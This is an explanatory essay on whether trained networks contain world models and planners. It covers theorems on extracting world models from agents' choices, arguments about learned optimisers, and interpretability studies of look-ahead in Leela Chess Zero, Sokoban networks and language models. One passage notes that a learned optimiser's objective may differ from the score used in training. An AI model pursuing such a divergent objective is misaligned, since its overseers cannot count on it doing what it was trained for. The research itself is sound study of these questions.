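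Suppose a system uses a barometer to decide whether to cancel a sailing trip. As long as nobody interferes, it needs to know only that a low reading goes with storms. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand and tells the system, it can keep choosing well only if it knows that the weather moves the needle, not the other way round. By observing the system's choices under enough changes of this kind, one can work out which causes it has learned.

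### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues then studied agents that stay in one environment but receive many goals. They assume the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The odds of each outcome of an action in a given state never change. The agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

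They also assume that the agent is competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. They prove that an observer who has only the agent's policy can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

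If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even with a δ of 0.9, the error is at most about 0.02 at depth 10,001. When δ is small and the depth n is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a robot can press a lift button, and that the door opens on 70% of presses. We give the robot this goal: "Either wave your left arm and then press the button ten times with the door opening at most k times, or wave your right arm and then press it ten times with the door opening more than k times." The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so all it can do is pick the likelier option, and the arm it waves shows us which one it picked. We then repeat the question with different values of k:

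| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best arm to wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches arms at k = 7, so we correctly estimate the probability at 7/10. A less competent robot, with a δ of 0.5, may pick an option whose chance of success is only half the other's, so it could switch at 6 or 8, and our estimate would be off by 0.1. More presses reduce the error. By asking similar questions about every state and action, we can recover the whole world model without looking inside the robot.

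For short-sighted agents, however, whose only goals are about what happens immediately after their next action, Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices don't narrow the range of values any single probability could have. To open the door with one press, the robot only has to know which of two buttons is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether their chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%.

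The theorem applies only to agents that are competent at every goal, which is a severe requirement, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet it. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

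### Weaker assumptions

Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. An agent that randomises its choices must still learn about its environment, although its choices reveal the environment less precisely.

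In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average over a set of tests, and derives that it needs memory. Suppose a robot must bet on whether a kettle will boil but can't see inside it. The chance is 90% if someone filled the kettle earlier and 10% if not. A robot that doesn't remember which happened must bet the same way in both cases. If it always bets on boiling, it wins 90% of the time with the full kettle, which is the best possible, but only 10% of the time with the empty one, where betting against boiling would win 90%. It therefore loses none of the achievable success in the first case and 89% in the second, or about 44% on average. Betting at random doesn't reduce the average loss, so a robot that does better must have some memory of whether the kettle was filled.

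Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither keeps distinctions that the tests don't require, their memories must be the same except for how they are labelled. This supports Yudkowsky's expectation that capable systems will converge in what they believe. But nothing forces an agent to keep track of facts that no test depends on, and two agents could tell the same situations apart by quite different methods.

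Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent cannot meet the original demand for uniform competence if it is less than optimal and responds only to the current state and the goal. No failure rate below 100% holds for goals of every depth, because small errors build up. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance at one step has only about 37% of the best possible chance on a goal that repeats the step 100 times.

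Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that buys things on websites may need an accurate model of logging in and checking out, but can be wrong about pages it never visits. For an agent that does well on the relevant tests, their bound on the error is much tighter than the earlier theorem's. At depth 100, with a failure rate of 5% and a true probability of 0.5, it is about 0.02 instead of about 0.07. But the certifying algorithm needs the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent only on transitions whose probabilities the tester already knows. Outside the certified transitions, a model that fits the agent's behaviour may be wrong about the world.

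The other extreme is an agent with a single goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much we learn about an environment from being told the best policy for one reward function. If the environment has n states and m actions, and we start out knowing nothing about it, we learn exactly n log m bits, because there are m^n possible policies and each is best in an equal share of possible environments.

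With 20 states and 4 actions, that comes to 40 bits, whereas a full description of the environment needs 1,520 separate probabilities. A lookup table that lists one of four moves for each of 20 states is also exactly 40 bits long. So a lookup table for a maze does contain information about the maze, but only as much as its entries can hold.

### From a world model to a planner

Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove a world model exists in a capable agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) goes further and concludes from the theorems that the agent must plan with the model. It argues that a system with a lookup table could only interpolate naively when given a new type of goal, so a system that copes with a wide range of circumstances must carry a world model and run it continuously. The point about tables is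 fair when a table has no entry for the new goal, but the theorems don't show that the system runs its world model.

A table can pass the test in their proof. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With 50 bets on each, the proof uses 100,000 questions. A table could store the right first move for each question, along with 400 entries for how to get from any state to any other. It would do as well as possible on all these goals without searching, and an observer could recover an accurate world model from its answers. Someone would have needed to know the environment to fill in the table, so Garrabrant's point about causal history applies here too.

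Anyone who recovered the model could run a search on it to get plans for goals that the table doesn't cover. So a system without a planner may contain most of what somebody would need to build one.

Researchers call the inference from successful behaviour to an internal planner the agent structure problem. Altair's research group, Dovetail, describes it in *Agent structure problem* as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* discusses an ambitious version, for which Thomas Kwa offered a prize. The goal is to show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very likely contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system grows larger or more powerful.

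Nobody had proved this when Wentworth wrote the post, and the later theorems establish only the world model part. Disproving it would be hard too. Wentworth wouldn't be surprised if a counterexample worked only under very specific conditions, in which case he would change the statement and keep the idea. He wants a disproof to show that nothing basically like the claim is true. That standard is reasonable for a conjecture still taking shape, but it means a single counterexample, such as a lookup table or a wasp, can't refute the claim. Altair's group has had to ask more basic questions, such as what a "planning module" could look like and how it relates to search. Until somebody answers them, the theorem's conclusion isn't precise enough to prove.

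Even a proof that an agent contains a planner would leave open whether the planner was simple, because the theorems put no limit on how complicated an agent's procedure may be. The best argument for a compact planner is still Yudkowsky's, that a rulebook would have to be too long. The number of possible goals strengthens this argument, since Cifuentes notes that it grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A number that grows like 2^(2^n) has more than 300 digits by the time n is 10, so no computer could store a table with an entry for every goal, whereas the instructions for a path search are no longer for deep goals than for shallow ones. But a system that only faces a small fraction of those goals doesn't need entries for the rest.

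## Does training favour one general planner over many special rules?

Training tests a network on only some goals, so a collection of special rules may score as well as a planner, even though no network can store an answer for every goal. People who expect training to produce a planner usually argue that a planner handles varied tasks better and is simpler than the rules it would replace.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave both arguments their best-known form. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search itself; its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches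 through settings of the weights. If the trained network also searches, it is a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser", and its objective may differ from the score that training used.

A learned optimiser need not be a general planner. A network that could only search for good chess moves would still be a learned optimiser.

### The argument from varied tasks

The work of finding good actions can happen during training or while the network is running. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so training can do all the work in advance. But if most situations are new, rules prepared in advance have to cover every situation that might come up, while a search only has to deal with the current one.

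Hubinger and colleagues express this in a small model. Training chooses the amount of search x that maximises the total work done on each situation:

x* = arg max_x [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

N is the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. P is the total work that training can do, and f(x) is the part of that work needed to build a network that can do x units of searching. The remaining work, P − f(x), goes into preparing rules and must be divided among all N situations.

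Suppose that P is 1,000, that each unit of search costs 50 units of training to build, and that the network can do at most 20 units of search:

| Number of situations | Work on each with no search | Work on each with full search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000/10 = 100 | 0/10 + 20 = 20 |
| 100 | 1,000/100 = 10 | 0/100 + 20 = 20 |

With these numbers, search is better once there are more than 50 situations.

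Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most questionable here is that every situation needs a completely different policy, because a heuristic is useful precisely when it works in many situations. If ten rules can handle the hundred situations, training can divide its work among those ten, with little need for search. Variety therefore favours search only if the situations share few exploitable patterns.

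The paper suggests that chess positions vary so much that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like search to play well. Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside game-playing networks. The paper also suggests that training on data about people may encourage learned optimisers. People plan, so a system that predicts them may need to reason about planning, and could then use the same machinery to plan for itself. This possibility matters more now that developers train language models on human writing. However, a system can often predict people from their habits, without reasoning about their plans.

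### The argument from simplicity

A planner can be a compressed version of a large set of rules, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a rulebook. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so Hubinger and colleagues expect it to favour planners when good performance would otherwise require a very complicated policy.

Wentworth counts weights to explain why training favours compact solutions. A solution may need only some of a network's weights to have particular values. The rest can take any values, so the fewer weights a solution fixes, the more settings of the network contain it. In a network of 100 on-off switches, for example, a solution that fixes 20 switches leaves 2^80 possible settings, while one that fixes 30 leaves 2^70. The more compact solution works in 1,024 times as many settings, so training is more likely to find it.

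Real weights vary continuously, but a similar argument applies. Wentworth adds that a network facing varied problems can save weights by reusing a few general parts. Search is especially suited to such reuse, because a planner that accepts any goal can also solve its own subproblems.

The argument is weaker because training starts from one setting and improves it in small steps, instead of picking at random from the settings that work. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training can therefore reach a learned optimiser only if there is a path to it along which performance keeps improving, at least roughly. If most of a search algorithm has to be in place before it helps at all, training may never build it. Heuristics have an advantage because each one can help a little by itself.

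### The cost of searching

In 2022 Ivan Vendrov objected that this argument uses the wrong kind of simplicity. Description length measures how long a program is and ignores how long it takes to run. This measure suits human programmers, whose time usually costs more than a computer's. An extreme example is sorting a hand of cards by shuffling it until it comes out in order. This method is very short to describe, but ten cards would take about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

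Developers fix the size of a network before training it, which limits how much it can compute. Vendrov imagined a limit of 50 steps in series, each with up to 100 million multiplications and additions. A network that uses some of this computation to search, by comparing options, has less left for a direct policy, which maps the situation straight to an action. He therefore thought that training was much less likely to produce search than people in the field believed, and that a diffuse bundle of heuristics might well do better than search.

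The objection also weakens the argument from counting weights. A search program is short because it uses a loop to repeat the same instructions. A standard language model has no loop within a single pass. Each layer has its own weights, so repeating a step in 50 layers requires weights for that step in all 50. A ten-line program may therefore constrain a great many weights.

Vendrov allowed that search might still work better in environments with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random. He also noted that evolution differs from present-day training because a brain's design has to fit into a genome, which favours short descriptions. His objection concerns only systems that compare options, so training could still produce sophisticated systems that pursue a target as a thermostat does.

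Hubinger and colleagues had already expected a penalty on the length of the learned algorithm to favour learned optimisers, and a penalty on its running time to disfavour them. They also thought that if developers spend far more computation on training a system than on running it, most of the optimisation should usually happen during training. The disagreement is largely about which pressure is stronger.

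### Counting bits in a maze

Suppose a walker may start at any cell of a 10-by-10 maze and has to reach any other cell. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs of start and goal. A table that stores which of four directions to move for each pair needs 2 bits per pair, or 19,800 bits in total. A map needs 180 bits, one for each place where there could be a wall between two neighbouring cells.

| | 10-by-10 maze | 20-by-20 maze |
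|---|---|---|
| Start–goal pairs | 9,900 | 159,600 |
| Move table | 19,800 bits | 319,200 bits |
| Map of the internal walls | 180 bits | 760 bits |
| Table entries read per move | 1 | 1 |
| Cells a search may examine per move | up to 100 | up to 400 |

Besides the map, the planner needs a search program. If that takes 2,000 bits, the planner takes 2,180 bits in the small maze and 2,760 in the large one. Doubling the sides of the maze makes the table about 16 times as long but adds only 580 bits to the planner. The planner is slower to run than the table, though it can save some time by remembering its route.

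If the goal is fixed, the table is shorter than the planner. It needs only 99 entries, or 198 bits, in the small maze and 798 bits in the large one. The planner's map alone takes almost as many bits, and the search program adds more. In this example the planner's advantage in length comes from the variety of goals, and a bigger maze doesn't help it much by itself.

This seems to conflict with an example in the 2019 paper, which suggests that training on a single maze might still produce a general maze-solver. In that example, the network receives the maze as an input, so it doesn't have to store a map. A fixed route of 99 moves takes 198 bits to store, far less than our search program, but a route of 5,000 moves takes 10,000 bits. If the route is long enough, the search program is shorter than the stored route, even when there is only one route to store. Whether training then finds the search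 program depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions.

### Does good search have to be slow?

Wentworth replied that Vendrov was describing brute-force search, whereas he himself meant general-purpose search. Good general-purpose search methods rely little on listing and testing options. For example, gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't try settings of the weights one by one, and people spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies.

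Vendrov agreed that people consider few options, perhaps a few dozen, but thought this made their reasoning "not very search-like". He noted that A* and gradient descent typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, while some methods evaluate none. Elimination, for example, solves simultaneous equations without guessing a value. Another participant complained that Wentworth's definition covered every way of solving problems, including lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems.

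This dispute is partly about terminology. For the question of a simple core, it matters whether a network can plan for new goals, not whether it does so by listing options. A general method still has to fit within Vendrov's budget.

In a small maze, a good method does fit. A network could start with the distances between neighbouring cells, join pairs of one-move trips to find all trips of up to two moves, join those to find all trips of up to four, and so on. Seven rounds cover trips of up to 128 moves, and no shortest route in a 10-by-10 maze is longer than 99 moves. In each round, the network tries every cell as a halfway point for every start and goal, which takes 100 × 100 × 100 = 1 million small sums. Even if each round takes several steps, this is well within 50 steps of 100 million operations.

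In a 100-by-100 maze, however, the same method needs a trillion sums per round. Wentworth's reply therefore shows that planning can take much less computation than Vendrov assumes, but large problems still require shortcuts that suit the environment. The reply also doesn't show that training would find the method.

### A compact algorithm for modular addition

Researchers can check what training finds by examining very small networks. A popular test is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 7 + 8 is 3 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.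 Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The network had learned to place each number on a circle and add numbers by adding their angles. It did this at five frequencies. At frequency k, adding 1 turns the hand by k/113 of a full circle. If we leave out some weighting factors, the network's score for a possible answer c to the sum a + b is

score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The cosine of zero is 1, its highest value, so the right answer gets the highest score at every frequency. But a single frequency barely separates it from some wrong answers. Two of the network's frequencies were 14 and 35:

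| Answer | Score at frequency 14 | Score at frequency 35 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Wrong by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Wrong by 42 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.29 |

Any one frequency barely separates the right answer from some of the wrong ones, but the other frequencies separate those more widely, so the five together clearly identify the right answer. The network did much worse when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five, and slightly better when they removed everything else.

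They also found that the network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes of training. Over the next 8,000 it built the circular method, although its results on new sums hardly improved. It then lost the memorised answers, and its results on new sums jumped. The networks never made this jump without weight decay (a part of training that steadily shrinks the weights) or some similar pressure.

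This is good evidence that training can replace a memorised table with a compact algorithm, and that a preference for simpler solutions can cause the change. But small weights are not quite the same as a short description, and the circular method involves no planning.

Later studies found similar solutions in many other networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a small set of frequencies in networks that read their inputs one at a time. Chance may still affect details such as the frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network that happen to start out well placed come to dominate during training.

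Networks also differ in how they combine the two numbers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) contrasts the "clock" method, which needs multiplication to add the angles, with a "pizza" method, which simply adds the two points on the circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods are versions of one abstract algorithm, although the difference at first looked like evidence against the idea that networks converge on one solution. In this algorithm, each neuron, a small computing unit, responds to a group of possible answers, and the right answer is the one that the active neurons' groups have in common. For example, if one group contains the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and another contains those that leave 10 when divided by 13,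 the only whole number below 91 in both groups is 10.

This pattern appeared in networks of one to four layers, and the number of frequencies they used grew only with the logarithm of the clock's size. The simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs, used every available frequency. So a network's design affects how compact its solution is, even on the same task.

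### A bundle of heuristics for arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models, with between 6 and 70 billion weights, solve ordinary arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. It found that the models combine many simple rules instead of using a general algorithm or a memorised list of sums. Individual neurons respond to patterns in the numbers, and each slightly raises the scores of some answers. One neuron, for instance, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180.

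Such rules can work together. Suppose another neuron favours results ending in 8. Together, the two neurons leave 158, 168 and 178 as the best candidates. A third neuron that favours results between 140 and 165 would then be enough to select 158, the right answer.

In the main model that Nikankin and colleagues analysed, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to answer correctly. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually cut accuracy less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because several rules support each answer.

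The researchers also examined one model at different stages of training. The rules developed gradually, and already accounted for most of its correct answers at the earliest stage examined. Unlike in modular addition, they saw no sign of a compact algorithm taking over. But they chose the categories of rule themselves, and might have missed a structure that people don't easily recognise. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it hard to use the column method that children learn.

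Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, interpret similar models differently. They found that three language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argue that the models add by rotating these circles, much as the small networks did. Their interventions strongly support the helix, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they accept that the models may also use other methods.

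These accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that follows a circle of period 10 will respond to answers with a particular last digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a heuristic. McCracken's abstract algorithm also works by narrowing down groups of answers. But in modular addition a few frequencies explain nearly all the neurons, whereas nobody has found an equally short description of arithmetic in language models. Even when each part of a system looks like a rule, we have to check whether something simple generates those rules before we call the system a bundle of heuristics.

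A bundle of rules can also be more general than the name suggests. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, as word problems and as computer code. A core group of neurons served all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. The models therefore don't need a separate set of rules for each way of writing a problem.

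Differences in training may explain why the small networks learned a more compact method. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on only one kind of sum, for 40,000 passes with strong weight decay. A language model has to predict every kind of text, and may gain little from replacing rules that already get most sums right. None of these studies tested this explanation directly. If it is right, we should expect compact methods for tasks that take up much of a system's training and require high accuracy.

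### More time to think

All these experiments studied networks that had to answer immediately. Many current language models instead write a long chain of reasoning first, which weakens Vendrov's premise of a fixed budget. The model runs the whole network again for each token it writes, and it can read what it wrote earlier. If one pass allows 50 steps in series, writing 1,000 tokens allows 50,000 steps. The model could examine the 400 cells of the larger maze one after another and keep a written record of where it had been.

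Hubinger and colleagues anticipated this effect in general terms when they argued that a system that can save and recall intermediate results has more time for its computations, which reduces the implicit penalty on slow methods such as search. Writing out intermediate results also lets the network run the same step in a loop, which it couldn't do before. The same weights process every token, so the network can store one step of a search once and use it hundreds of times. This restores much of the argument that training favours a general planner because it is more compact than many special rules.

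Extra time costs developers money because they pay for every token, and they may train models to reach answers quickly. A mixture of stored rules and search may then do best. Suppose nine trips in ten through the small maze end at one of five popular cells. A table for those five goals takes 5 × 99 × 2 = 990 bits, and the walker needs to search on only one trip in ten.

More time also makes heuristics more powerful. Someone who has memorised the sums of single digits and knows how to carry can add numbers of any length on paper. A language model can do the same with a small set of learned rules and enough room to write. The general method then lies in the sequence of written steps, so a researcher who examined a single pass through the network might find only the rules.

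## What planning has been found inside trained networks

Researchers have nevertheless looked for planning inside single passes and found some in several networks. Most of their studies are about look-ahead, which is computation that represents future actions or states and uses them to choose the present action. Showing that a network looks ahead requires evidence that it represents a future action or state, and separate evidence that it uses the representation.

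### How to test for planning

Researchers usually find out what a network represents by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) as its input. The probe learns to predict something from them, such as the move the network will make two turns later. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain that information.

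This doesn't show that the network plans. With the lookup table from the maze, a probe that reads the walker's current square could learn to predict its fifth move from now perfectly, even though the program only ever deals with the next move. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that a flexible enough probe can score well by memorising the right labels. As a check, researchers often train the same probe on a network with random weights and see how much worse it does.

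Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by changing that representation and checking whether the network's action changes. They may set some activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with activations from a run on a slightly different input (patching). If overwriting the activations that seem to represent a future move changes the present move, and overwriting other activations has little effect, the network was probably relying on that future move.

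Both tests can miss a kind of search that nobody thought to look for. *Searching for Search* explains that chess masters remember positions from real games by treating groups of pieces as units, and that they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A network might likewise search through compressed concepts instead of moves. Or it might search for threats, since any good plan must deal with them, and never represent a complete sequence of moves. In either case, a probe for candidate moves could find nothing.

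A test can also seem to find something that isn't there. Researchers trained probes to detect "king safety" in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess. *Searching for Search* points out that the probes may have picked up something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces left on the board. Changing the activations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it is hard to change what a network represents about the king without also changing related representations.

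### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess program built around a neural network. Like AlphaGo Zero, it normally combines its network with a tree search that engineers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes one position and, in a single pass, assigns a probability to every legal move. Even without search, it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

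The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. So if it represents a future move, the information might be in the activations for the square where the piece will land. To find positions in which simple heuristics would probably fail, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves.

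For each puzzle they made a slightly altered position, for example with one piece added, that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original position and patched in the activations of one square at a time from the altered one. They measured the effect in log odds:

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds that Leela assigns to the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. The landing square of the first move and the square that differed between the positions were bound to matter at some stage. Among the other 61 squares, even the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take the probability from 50% to 37%.

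The researchers also found one way this information reaches the present decision. Leela is a transformer, like most language models, and transformers move information between positions through units called attention heads. One of Leela's 360 heads often copies information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this link lowered the log odds by over 1.5. Cutting the head's 4,095 other links together had a much smaller effect. A probe also identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

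Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly through the layers. When they blocked the relevant heads from moving information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A network without a loop needs new weights each time it repeats a step, so one would expect it to have many similar heads.

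This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only along one line of play and in puzzles that call for it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined whether Leela also considers alternative lines. In 609 puzzles, the network was almost equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network compares where the two lines lead.

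Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was close to the limit. Part of the mechanism seems reusable, because the head that links the third move to the first responds to the same pattern of landing squares when it occurs later in the line. But other parts are specialised. The same head matters most when checkmate is near, and a different one is more active when it isn't. For some patterns of moves, no single head matters much. Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching and suggested testing the network on chess with slightly different rules.

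Even when Leela's look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found thousands of puzzles in which it would have chosen the winning move after a middle layer but chose a different move after the last. In these "forgotten" puzzles, the landing square of the third move still mattered, and probes could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

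Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. The later layers gave more weight to safety, for instance by reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers pushed the activations in the opposite direction, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved, so the change did more than make its moves riskier.

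Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and on average it put 93.1% of its weight on the right move, which suggests that the targets did not teach Leela to avoid these moves. The network had apparently learned a preference for safe play that works in most games and then applied it in positions where it fails. So Leela contains both look-ahead and heuristics, and the heuristics sometimes override the look-ahead.

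Leela was also trained on games in which a tree search chose the moves, so it had a planner to imitate. Its look-ahead shows that a network can learn planning from a planner's moves, but is weaker evidence that training would produce planning without such examples.

### Plans in Sokoban

The best evidence that training can produce planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), by Guez and colleagues, introduced a network whose layers run several times before each move. The researchers gave it no planner or model of the game, and relied on ordinary reinforcement learning to produce whatever planning the game required.

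The network did about as well as programs with built-in planners, such as MuZero. Its solve rate improved by 4.7% when it received the opening picture ten times before it had to move. Extra time helps planners but can also help other methods, so this result alone did not show whether the network was planning.

Two later groups looked inside networks of this type. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues used probes to find a representation of the plan that influences the network's actions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported that the network sometimes delays a push it can't undo by moving in a cycle, and that its plan changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times.

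Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how the plan forms. The network keeps 96 maps of the board, called channels. In some of them, a high value on a square means that the network will later push a box on that square in a particular direction, such as right. The researchers could read much of the plan from these values without training a probe.

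The following simplified example shows how a plan grows. Suppose that a box stands on the first square of a corridor and the marked square is the fifth:

| Round | Squares marked "push right" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | A box is on square 1, and a push from square 4 reaches the marked square |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | The path from the box grows forward, and the path from the marked square grows backward |

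The two paths have now met, and the plan is complete. If there is a wall on square 3, the network gives that square a negative value. This value spreads back along the path and erases the last few steps, so a route that turns off earlier can replace them. Where two possible paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the channels. They could make the network take a different action of their choice in 86% of cases by rewriting the channels for box movements. Erasing what the 59 channels that hold paths had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The first group is larger, but erasing the stored information from 37 channels chosen at random from it still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

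The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. When the researchers made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40 by 40 level. A rule for extending a path one square at a time works on a board of any size, whereas a table of moves for small boards would be useless on a level this large. The network's layers run in a loop, so it can store this rule once and apply it repeatedly. The researchers found similar rules in four other networks they trained separately.

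This method has much in common with the path search in the maze. It represents what each push would do, starts from both the boxes and the marked squares, and abandons routes that fail. But *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found that the network improves one plan step by step, rather than producing several complete plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. The method may therefore not count as search under a strict definition, such as the one Hubinger and colleagues use for learned optimisers. The network can still plan a route to a marked square wherever that square is.

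Someone can move the marked squares, but can't give the network a different kind of goal, such as trapping a box in a corner or reaching the exit in as few steps as possible. The network also has only 1.29 million weights, far fewer than a language model. Training did find a compact planner in this case, but only for one game.

### Rhymes and other plans in language models

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets. Although the model writes one token at a time, it represents possible rhymes at the line break, before it writes the first word of the second line. It then writes a line that leads up to one of them, rather than writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end.

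In a later study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". The model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and they could detect "fight" in its activations at the start of that line. When they replaced this representation with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The change from "coming" to "morning" is evidence of planning, because a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line would not be expected to change the word before it.

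Results from other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, in rhyming and answering questions. But *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvised its rhymes. The same study found evidence that training a model to follow instructions refines its planning but doesn't create it, which suggests that some planning comes from learning to predict text.

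Part of the disagreement may be about what to count as planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it, not "a". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and the models that planned represented "accountant" early enough to affect this choice. The ability increased with size, and even the less successful models of 4 to 8 billion weights had the beginnings of a planning mechanism.

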